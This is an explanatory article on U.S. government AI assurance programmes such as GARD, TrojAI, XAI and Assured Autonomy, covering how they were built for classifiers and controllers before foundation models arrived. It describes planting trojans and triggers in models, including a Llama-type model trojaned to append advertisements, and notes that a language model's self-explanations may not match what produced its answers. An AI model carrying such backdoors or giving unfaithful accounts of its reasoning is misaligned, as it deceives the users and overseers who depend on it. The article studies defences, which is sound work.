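# Government AI assurance programmes overtaken by the shift to foundation models

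## What the programmes set out to assure, and what changed

In engineering, assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Government AI assurance programmes are fixed-term research programmes in which a public agency pays outside teams to find ways of doing this for AI systems. Several governments started such programmes in the second half of the 2010s. In the United States the main sponsors were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence services. France and Germany set up programmes for their industries.

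Officials designed the early programmes mostly for AI systems with one narrow job, such as telling road signs apart. While the programmes were still running, the field moved to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Large language models, which work with text, are the main kind. They behave differently enough from a road-sign reader that evidence about one may be of little use in assessing the other.

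### How a fixed-term programme works

A DARPA programme starts with a programme manager, who defines the problem and the milestones. Programme managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. The agency then publishes a solicitation, usually a Broad Agency Announcement, which sets out its research interests and the criteria for selecting proposals. Universities, companies and laboratories bid, and the winners, known as performers, do the research under contract or grant until the end date. DARPA says programmes last an average of three to five years, and that about 100 managers run roughly 250 programmes at any one time.

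DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the solicitation for a programme on deceptive inputs, sets out a typical structure. DARPA planned a 48-month programme with a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each. Each phase had harder tests and higher targets than the one before, with a review near its end. DARPA also reserved the right to fund work through options at the end of a phase, so it could decide at each stage whether to continue funding. IARPA planned a shorter programme on hidden triggers, TrojAI, with one base year and one option year. Funding for the option year depended on performance and available funds.

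Under this arrangement, a programme's goals are oldest at the final tests, when they matter most. DARPA wrote GARD's final-phase targets in February 2019 for tests that it scheduled for 2023. The person who wrote the goals may also have left by then. The GARD solicitation named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager, and DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office, named Bruce Draper as project lead. TrojAI also changed managers, from Jeff Alstott in 2019 to Kristopher Reese by the time of the final report.

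### The systems the designers had in mind

The programmes most often set out to assure classifiers, models that take an input and pick one label from a fixed list. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued jointly with IARPA, called for classifiers that sort small images into five classes in the opening stage, a task comparable to reading German traffic signs. A photograph of a stop sign has one right label, which a tester can write down before running the model, so testers can assess a classifier by counting its correct answers. DARPA's main scores for GARD were three such measures: accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and accuracy under attack with a defence in place.

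The designers were concerned with two kinds of sabotage. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately alters so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the attacker adds static to an image, too faint for people to notice, and the model confidently mislabels it. The attacker doesn't change the model but exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office gave the example of a model learning traffic signs. An attacker slips a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them into the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests. Once it is in a self-driving car, the attacker can make the car run a stop sign by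 putting a sticky note on the sign.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes false alarms as a persistent problem. A detector that finds a coloured patch causing strong misclassification may have found a planted trigger or a natural weakness in a clean model. The test team therefore trained its models to resist adversarial examples, so that any remaining weakness was more likely to be a real trojan.

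The second kind of system was a small reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. TrojAI's LavaWorld task is a good example, although the test team built it only in 2023. The agent crosses a grid towards a green goal square, past a line of lava with a single safe gap, and sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Reaching the goal at step *t* of a maximum *T* earns 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so an agent that takes half the allowed steps gets 0.55. Anything else earns nothing. To plant a trojan, the testers used a shift in the numbers in the agent's view as a trigger, and rewarded the agent for walking into the lava when the trigger was present. The 714 agents in this round were tiny, averaging about a third of a megabyte each by the sizes that Reese and colleagues list. Assuring one of them means running it many times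 in the simulator and checking its behaviour against a one-line rule.

A learned controller in a vehicle has to be assured differently because it is part of a larger machine. Engineers call such a part a learning-enabled component. It might turn camera and radar readings into steering commands, with no list of labels to check them against. Engineers can still set a limit on the vehicle in advance, for example that it must stay in its lane or keep a certain distance from the car ahead. Assurance then means evidence that the whole vehicle stays within that limit, even though nobody wrote the component's behaviour line by line. The component cannot be judged alone because, as in the sticky-note case, a wrong label does no damage until the car acts on it.

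For all of these systems, someone can write down acceptable behaviour before testing begins, as a label, a reward or a limit.

The designers did consider language. DARPA required GARD's teams to work on still images and on audio or video, and listed text as optional. At GARD's launch, DARPA (2019) described a path from images to video, audio and more complex systems. IARPA named text classification and question-answering as possible later stages of TrojAI, and the programme reached text in 2021. But its first text task was judging the sentiment of a passage, which needs only a classifier that reads words and returns a label.

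### The shift, 2019 to 2023

DARPA posted the GARD solicitation on 12 February 2019. Two days later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, meaning a model trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, adjusted during training) and was trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its scores on them were far from the best and that it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. A programme manager reading the announcement would have had little reason to change a four-year plan.

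The table shows the later steps against GARD's planned 48 months, counted from December 2019, the start date DARPA told bidders to assume. The dates for ChatGPT and Llama come from Reese and colleagues.

| Date | Release | What outsiders could obtain | Month of GARD's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | At first, only a much smaller version | Before the start |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Text from the model, through OpenAI's interface | 7 |
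| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Conversation with a model on OpenAI's servers | 36 |
| February 2023 | Llama, from Meta | The weights themselves | 39 |

By the time the shift to foundation models was clear, GARD had a year left. TrojAI's original two-year term would have ended during 2022, and the programme lasted into the era of large language models only because it was extended that year.

Llama mattered to the agencies because it was an open-weight model, meaning that people outside Meta could hold a copy of its weights. IARPA had specified that TrojAI's detectors would receive a model's full internals, including its connection weights. One family of detectors looked for statistical oddities in those weights, and another worked backwards through the model to reconstruct the trigger. Neither works through an interface that returns only text. The testers also needed models with known trojans,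 so they had to retrain copies themselves, and they ran every detector on machines cut off from the internet. A model available only on its owner's servers meets none of these conditions. Part of GARD's remit also required access to the weights, since its "white box" attacks assume an attacker who knows the network and all its weights.

Reese and colleagues therefore date the start of TrojAI's work on large language models to Llama's release. Weights of smaller language models had been available earlier (OpenAI released a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019), but the programme had lacked access to models resembling the ones people were beginning to use. Even with access, TrojAI's first large-language-model round, in April 2024, had only 24 models, compared with 1,200 in its first image round, so any score from it is rough. The 24 models averaged nearly 13 gigabytes each, some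 40,000 times the size of a LavaWorld agent.

### What is different about a language model

The most basic difference is that a language model's output has no single correct label. TrojAI's testers encountered this when they planted a subtler trojan in a Llama-type model. When the trigger was present, the model answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a related fictional product. It produced advertisements that were not in its training data, and many suited the question. A tester can detect the stop sign failure by comparing the model's label with the correct one. Here the answer is correct and the extra text is new each time, so the tester has to judge whether the model should have added it. Ordinary errors also require judgement, since two good summaries of a document need not share a sentence.

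One model also does many jobs. Early TrojAI rounds treated sentiment, name recognition and question-answering as separate tasks with separate models, but Reese and colleagues observe that general-purpose language models absorbed these once-distinct research topics. When OpenAI (2020) opened access to its models that June, it contrasted them with systems built for one use and invited people to try "virtually any English language task". Assurance, defined as evidence that a system behaves acceptably in its intended use, requires someone to have decided what that use is. With a general model, the customer may not decide until long after testing ends.

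The designers had looked further ahead on the question of suppliers. The U.S. Army Research Office built TrojAI for users who acquire models from vendors or open repositories and cannot see how they were trained. But the programme also assumed that users would have the complete model, and GPT-3 reached most customers as a service. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed the technology to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), which put another company between the developer and the eventual user. A public body that buys such a product may have no weights to inspect.

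A classifier's list of labels is fixed after training, but a language model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt (the text a user or developer supplies) and on any tools it can use. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the text it was given, and users could in effect program GPT-3 by showing it a few examples. A prompt can therefore change behaviour that a tester has already checked. Tools add to the difference by letting a model take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as write text. TrojAI's team admitted that the threats had come to include some it had not originally imagined, such as attacks that make a model drop its safety restrictions, and its tests still did not cover agents with tools.

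The earlier definition of a trojan applies to language models almost unchanged, as does the practice of testing on models that the performers have never seen. The scoring is harder to carry over, as is any target that an agency expressed as a share of correct answers.

### Four outcomes, and the evidence for each

A programme whose goals no longer fit the technology can end in at least four ways, and a single programme may show more than one of them.

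A programme's goals count as rewritten when the agency formally changes them mid-term. The best evidence is an amended solicitation or a contract change. The GARD solicitation provided for negotiated changes to the work in one case, a shortage of published attacks to study. Budget documents also help, because they describe how an agency plans to spend a programme's money in the coming year. New test rounds are more ambiguous. IARPA said from the outset that it would settle the details of each TrojAI stage as the work went along, so a round on text could fall within the original goals. The 2022 extension is firmer evidence of a change, because it added the removal of trojans to their detection.

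A programme's goals are narrowed when the agency keeps them on paper but the performers pursue only part of them. To show this, one must compare what was promised with the tests that were run and the papers that were published. Grant acknowledgements, in which researchers name their funders, connect papers to programmes, but they need careful reading because researchers often thank several funders at once. A paper on language models that acknowledges a contract from an image programme shows that some of the money reached that topic, but not that the agency changed its aims.

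Goals that expire stay unchanged until the programme's end date. The evidence would be a final evaluation against the original targets, followed by the end of funding. A problem is replaced when the agency hands it to a new programme. The evidence would be a new solicitation for the same problem, particularly one that refers to the older work. Reese and colleagues write that other programmes at DARPA and IARPA are looking to continue where TrojAI stopped, but this is a statement of intent and weaker evidence than a solicitation.

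The public record is uneven. IARPA's TrojAI page links to a leaderboard, the datasets, the documentation and the final report, so an outsider can follow the programme round by round. The summary on DARPA's *GARD* page still describes imperceptible changes that deceive a classifier, in nearly the words of the 2019 solicitation. DARPA warns in its archive that the staff who ran finished programmes may no longer be available to answer questions, and that it does not update the descriptions of those programmes. The GARD page could therefore look the same whether the performers had covered everything, dropped half of it or turned to language models in the last year. A topic's absence from such a page is weak evidence that a programme narrowed, and that claim needs support from the programme's tests, papers or budget.

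## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme was one of the earliest of these. Its researchers tried to show users why a model had reached a decision, which accuracy scores can't do, so that users could judge when to rely on the model and when to overrule it.

### The 2016 solicitation

DARPA published the solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, with proposals due on 1 November. It named David Gunning as programme manager. The programme aimed to produce machine-learning techniques that, combined with good ways of presenting explanations, would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a faulty system more after reading its explanation is worse off.

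DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, tended to produce the most accurate models but also the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA wanted better explanations "while maintaining a high level of learning performance", and planned to fund enough different techniques that future developers could choose how to balance the two. Teams could build explanations into deep networks, use models that people can read directly, or treat a finished model as a black box and infer from its inputs and outputs what drove its decisions.

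The programme had two test areas. In data analytics, a model would classify events in mixed material such as video and text for an intelligence analyst, who has to rule out false alarms. In autonomy, an agent would learn to carry out simulated missions through reinforcement learning and explain its higher-level decisions to the operator, who has to decide how to use it next time.

DARPA told bidders to plan for four years from 1 May 2017. Each team would test its system on problems of its own choosing for the first 18 months, then on common problems set by a government evaluator for the other 30. The schedule ended in May 2021 with the delivery of software toolkits. DARPA did not say in 2016 how good an explanation had to be. It called measuring explanations a research challenge in its own right and asked teams to propose their own measures for the first phase. It also warned that letting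 users correct a model's mistakes, the most ambitious item on its list, would be beyond most current techniques.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that eleven teams won contracts to build explainable systems. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory, where Aha worked, was the evaluator.

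### How the funded methods work

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image mattered to a model's decision. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) described a way to make one without looking inside the model. They worked at Boston University, which was part of a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, and the XAI programme paid for some of the research.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and mark each cell at random as "keep" or "hide", with equal odds.
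2. Stretch the grid to the size of the image, smooth its edges, shift it by a random number of pixels and lay it over the image, so that the hidden parts go dark.
3. Run the classifier on the masked image and note the score it gives to the label in question, say "cow".
4. Repeat this with thousands of masks. Then give each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible.

The importance of pixel λ is *S*(λ) ≈ 1/(*N* · E[*M*]) × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(λ), where *I* is the image, *M*ᵢ is one of the *N* masks, *f* is the classifier's score, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel and E[*M*] is the average value of the masks. If the score for "cow" averages 0.6 when an animal's head is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, the head gets an importance of 0.6. A patch of grass that doesn't affect the score gets about 0.4, because the head is visible in half of the masked images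 that show the grass.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the method on a photograph of sheep in which a standard classifier had detected a cow. The map showed a problem that a developer could act on. The model recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow, perhaps because its training data contained few black sheep.

RISE works on any image classifier that returns a score for a label. It relies on the image still making sense with about half of it missing, and it needs many runs of the classifier, 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged the heavy computation, and some of their maps were noisy.

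The second method explains an agent's choice of action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested it at Oregon State University, one of the eleven teams. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and then pick the action with the highest number. A user who sees only that one action scored 50 and another 40 learns little. The researchers therefore split the reward into named types before training and trained a separate network to predict each one. The total is the sum of the parts:

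*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*c(*s*, *a*), added up over the reward types *c*.

The researchers' agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map each turn. It had six reward types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and the interface drew a bar for each type under each possible attack. For example, if attacking a fort has a predicted reward of +90 for destroying enemy forts and −40 for harming friendly ones, while attacking a city has +45 and −5, the agent attacks the fort because its total of 50 is higher than the city's 40. The bars show the user that the agent accepted more expected harm to its own side. The researchers also made saliency maps for each bar by changing one meaningful thing at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or removing a tank, and measuring how much the prediction changed.

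Reward bars are exact because they add up to the number the agent acts on. But designers cannot attach them to a finished agent. They must be able to name the kinds of reward in advance, build the agent around those kinds, and give it few enough actions for a person to compare.

A third approach turns a network's internals into sentences. Gunning and Aha describe a system from Raytheon BBN, a research company, that answers questions about images. Its developers matched individual neurons (the network's computing units) to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network makes a decision, the system can name the concepts whose neurons were active, as in "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The method requires full access to the network, and each neuron must stand for something people have a word for. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things,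 the sentence will mislead.

The researchers disagreed about how to tell whether an explanation is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test explanations without human judges. A person asked to mark the important part of a photograph of a car will mark the car, but the model may have relied on the road, in which case a map highlighting the road is correct. They proposed removing pixels in order of claimed importance and measuring how fast the model's score falls. On one network, the area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 0.108 for their method, RISE, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which, unlike RISE, looks inside the model. Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's effectiveness must be judged by how much it helps its users. DARPA's goal required explanations to be both faithful to the model and useful to people, and an explanation can be either without being the other.

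### What the user studies found

For the first evaluations, the Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template with four conditions. Users did a task with the system and its explanations, with the same system but no explanations, with partial explanations, and with a leading non-explainable system. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, and the last condition shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable. Teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task and whether they trusted the system at the right times.

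In his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, who led the programme after Gunning, counts 12,700 participants across its user studies. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for instance on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Probably few of the unsupervised 85 per cent were the intelligence analysts and test operators for whom DARPA had designed the programme.

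Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only the decisions. This is the least informative result, since people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Explanations improved task performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, where they would be most useful for assurance. But the effort of reading them could also make users perform worse. Turek's slides give no effect sizes, and the one report he cites beside these lessons covers the first phase and dates from May 2019. The findings may therefore rest largely on tests that the teams chose for themselves.

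Turek reports that a self-driving system from Berkeley that could take advice from users as written rules improved their trust significantly more than explanations alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, and a rise in trust counts as a success only if the system deserved it.

The Oregon State experiment shows how mixed the results could be. Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course, and split them into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, one reward bars, one both and one neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's next attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

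People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars had a significant effect when the researchers pooled the groups that saw them (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was only marginal (p = 0.086). Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed something odd: the agent's estimates included heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because the agent sometimes made random moves during training and hit friendly units, and its estimates still allowed for those accidents after the random moves had stopped. The finished agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other choice, so a tester who watched only its behaviour could easily have missed this.

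Participants did less well at predicting the agent's actions, and no group improved over the session. At three of the decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none (the control group) did best. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had been shown, while one member of the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At a few decisions, every group scored no better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent but did not reliably improve their predictions, which matter more for assurance.

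Accuracy is harder to assess. The Berkeley team's Guided Zoom compares the evidence behind a classifier's first guess with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and corrects the guess if they don't match. According to Turek, it raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on a set of bird images and by 1.4 points on sets of dog and aircraft images. That is better than DARPA had asked for from an explanation tool, but it doesn't show that an explainable model can match an opaque one in general. Turek's chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is labelled "notional", as Gunning and Aha's was in 2019, so neither plots measurements.

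### What carries over to language models

RISE is still used in image work. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control when comparing explanation methods on models that inspect industrial products, with 4,000 masks, the same number Petsiuk and colleagues used for one of their networks. RISE is useful as a control because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, so if a method designed for a particular network does no better, its access to the internals has added nothing.

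Language models are a harder case, although several teams in the programme worked with text. Petsiuk and colleagues tried RISE on an image-captioning model, which predicts each word from the image and the words so far, so they could use the probability of a word in place of the score for a label. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street" they produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The calculation therefore works for a next-word predictor, and one could hide random parts of a prompt in the same way to see how the probability of the answer changes.

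The first obstacle is scale. RISE needed thousands of runs to rank 49 cells. A 500-word prompt has about ten times as many parts if each word counts as one, and a contract or a long conversation has far more. Hiding whole sentences at a time makes the problem manageable but gives a much coarser map. The second obstacle is that masking damages text more than photographs. A goldfish may still be recognisable with half its pixels dark, but removing the word "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning. The third obstacle seems the most serious. RISE explains one score, and without a label the tester would have to use the probability of the exact words the model wrote, so the map would partly explain the model's choice of phrase.

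Reward bars don't transfer to a model trained only to predict text, because there is no reward to split. Developers of an agent built on a language model could in principle name the kinds of reward in advance, but the agent's possible actions would include anything it can write, and nobody can compare bars for all of those. Outsiders can still match neurons to concepts if they have the model's weights and the neurons do correspond to concepts.

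A language model can be asked why it gave an answer, and it will reply in fluent sentences and take follow-up questions, which is close to the "explanation dialog" that DARPA wanted in 2016. But its explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer. Petsiuk and colleagues had already distinguished explainers that learn from human examples how to justify a decision from those that look for evidence of what caused it, and they doubted that the first kind were faithful to the model. A language model explaining itself looks more like the first kind, because it learned from text in which people give reasons, and it can predict such text well without its stated reasons matching its own computation. DARPA had allowed for this kind of explanation too, inviting some techniques that would use story generation to "rationalize" a system's decisions plausibly.

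The logic of the pixel-removal test still applies. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's debts. A tester removes the debts from the prompt and asks again, then restores them and changes only the applicant's address. If the advice stays the same after the first change but flips after the second, the stated reason was wrong. The tester can do this through an ordinary interface, without access to the model's weights. However, the tester has to guess which details to change, and a model that passes on one application may still give a false reason on the next. I am inferring this from how the methods work, not from trials on language models, but I see no way a fluent self-explanation can count as assurance until someone has tested it like this.

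The findings about people probably carry over best to foundation models, because they don't depend on how the model works. A chatbot's explanations can overload readers just as reward bars did, and the evaluator's four conditions would work for testing chatbots with little change. The preference for systems that explain themselves is more worrying now, since a model can easily produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

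### Expired, or finished on time

XAI kept its goals to the end. Gunning and Aha restated the 2016 goal almost word for word in 2019, and the plan changed little in between. The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, slightly later than the summer dates the solicitation implied. For the second phase, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the test problems together. DARPA had originally said that the evaluator would define them with the developers' help. XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit, dates the programme from 2017 to 2021, matching the original schedule.

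The goals expired by the definition used here, but "finished on time" is a fairer description, because "expired" suggests that DARPA watched the technology change and did nothing. GPT-3 came out eleven months before the planned end and ChatGPT eighteen months after it. There was little reason to redirect a programme in its last year towards a model that outsiders could reach only through OpenAI's interface. While it was running, the programme also contributed to IARPA's TrojAI, through a Carnegie Mellon team that worked with TrojAI on a tool for finding hidden triggers in image classifiers. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

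The goal has aged better than the methods. It was about users and their trust, and DARPA didn't tie it to a kind of model or a numerical target, so it would still make sense for a chatbot. That also means nobody can say exactly how far the programme fell short. The programme's public page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't help, since it still describes the first full evaluations as expected in November 2018.

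## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and its successor ANSR

In August 2017, while XAI was in its first months, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee the safety of machines that contain learning-enabled components. Explanations, the focus of XAI, help only when someone has time to read them, and a driverless car can go wrong faster than that. DARPA wanted "continual assurance". Under the official definition in DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), designers assure the system provisionally before it enters service, and the checking continues in operation as the system and its surroundings change.

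### The targets of 2017

DARPA posted the solicitation, HR001117S0045, on 18 August, according to HigherGov's contract listing, *Assured Autonomy* (2017). In a briefing for bidders, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) argued that ordinary testing could not show that autonomous systems were safe. He cited a RAND estimate that proving a self-driving car safe by driving it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. He also said that engineers could assure the safety of electronic brakes operated by a driver, but not of brakes that a neural network applies in response to sensor data.

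DARPA split the work into four technical areas. Design teams would build tools for verifying and simulating systems with learned parts, and monitoring teams would write software to monitor the system in operation and enforce hard safety limits. Another group would build assurance cases, structured arguments that link a safety claim to its evidence, in a form that a computer could re-evaluate while the vehicle was running. Platform teams would supply the vehicles and test problems. These areas depend on each other because much of the evidence about a learned component rests on assumptions that only a monitor can check during operation. For example, the evidence may hold only while camera images resemble those used in training.

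Neema's targets rose with each phase. A "dimension" here is one quantity that describes the system's state, such as a vehicle's speed or heading.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex ones |
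| Extra computing load from monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in a running assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

Neema marked the figures as illustrative and told bidders to propose their own measures, so the figures indicate DARPA's ambitions more than binding requirements. His plan ran from May 2018 to April 2022 in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, and ended with a capstone demonstration. His example platform was an unmanned ship that had to trail another vessel while obeying the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, but the example researchers went on to study for years was an aircraft.

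### Writing down a safety property

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for the programme, steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (CTE), which is the plane's distance to the left or right of the line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the plane's direction and the line. A hand-written controller converts these estimates into a steering angle.

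Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

The square means "at every moment". In many tests the plane started up to 8 metres off the line, where it would break this rule at once, so the researchers used a weaker formula:

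◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

This requires the plane to come within 1.5 metres at some point in the first ten seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the run. Because a pass or fail result gives a search program little guidance, their software also computes a robustness score, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. Under the first formula, a plane that strays at most 1.2 metres scores +0.3, and one that strays as far as 4 metres scores −2.5.

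Both formulas are about where the plane is, which a flight simulator knows exactly and can check at every moment.

The researchers, most of them from the University of California, Berkeley, then looked for conditions in which the plane broke the rule. Boeing gave them the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, and the plane's starting position and angle. TaxiNet met the weaker formula in only 55.2 per cent of runs, and in 9.1 per cent the plane left the runway.

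TaxiNet performed badly in the dim light of early morning. The plane veered off completely around 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. TaxiNet also performed unexpectedly badly on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, so they reran the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. They also reran the failed cases using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every one passed, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

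Retraining on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions raised the pass rate to 82 per cent and cut runway departures to 3.9 per cent. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions passed 83 per cent of the time and left the runway in 0.6 per cent of runs, though it still failed at the intersection. The tests were deliberately harsh, with the aircraft starting up to 30 degrees off course, so these figures aren't failure rates for normal taxiing.

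### Proving it for every image

Simulation can find failures but can't show that none are left. A proof has to cover every picture the camera might take, and a picture contains far more numbers than a position does. A Stanford team studied a version of the taxiing network that took a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The usual method divides the possible inputs into cells and analyses each one. Splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸, while splitting the plane's offset and heading into 100 slices each would give 10,000.

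Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to work with the smaller number. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the runway image that the camera would see from a given position. It takes the plane's offset *p*, its heading error *θ* and two extra numbers that stand for variations such as how visible a centreline dash is. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives one network that goes from a position to an estimate of that position, with the picture in the middle. The rest of the system is simple arithmetic:

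*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*

Here *φ* is the steering angle, *v* is the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres, and Δ*t* is the time step. If the network estimates that the plane is 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers about 1.5 degrees back towards it. If the network wrongly estimates that the plane is 0 metres off, the controller does not steer and the plane stays 2 metres off.

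For each cell of positions, a verification tool calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network could command from anywhere in the cell. The equations then give every cell the plane could enter next. Cells off the runway get the value 1, and every other cell takes the highest value among the cells reachable from it:

*F*(*c*) = max *F*(*c*′), over all cells *c*′ reachable from *c*

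A cell that ends with *F* = 0 is safe, because no sequence of steps from it leads off the runway. A cell with *F* = 1 is undecided, because the tool rounds its ranges outwards and may have found a path off the runway that the plane could never take.

Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the plane stays on the runway and reaches an area near its centre within a few seconds, but only for images that the generator can produce. They had trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image it could make. This shows how well the generator covers its training set, but not how well it covers conditions missing from that set, such as a crossing runway or an afternoon shadow. Fremont's team had found failures of this kind in Boeing's version.

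The networks also had to be small and of a simple type. Verification tools mostly handle plain layered networks with simple arithmetic in each unit, so Katz and colleagues first trained a more powerful generator and then a simpler one to imitate it. An industrial taxiing network described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It took colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers, some 1,700 times as many as in the Stanford proof. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the small errors that had built up at each step of the calculation. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of possible positions was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system for which the older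 method could not prove a single state safe. Its images had 24 times as many values as those in the taxiing problem, but still far fewer than a full camera image.

Other work avoided analysing the network's internals. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong and analyses the rest of the system on that basis. Its limit on cross-track error was looser than Boeing's, at 8 metres, the point at which the plane leaves the taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the network as an imperfect classifier of positions and the whole system as a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. Both approaches work with larger networks, but the first ignores the fact that the network is usually right, and the second produces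 probabilities that are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them.

### Handing over to something simpler

Aviation software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers normally show this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that their tests exercise all of it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that this fails for a neural network because no part of its code corresponds to a design intention. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, therefore accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and built a system to contain that behaviour.

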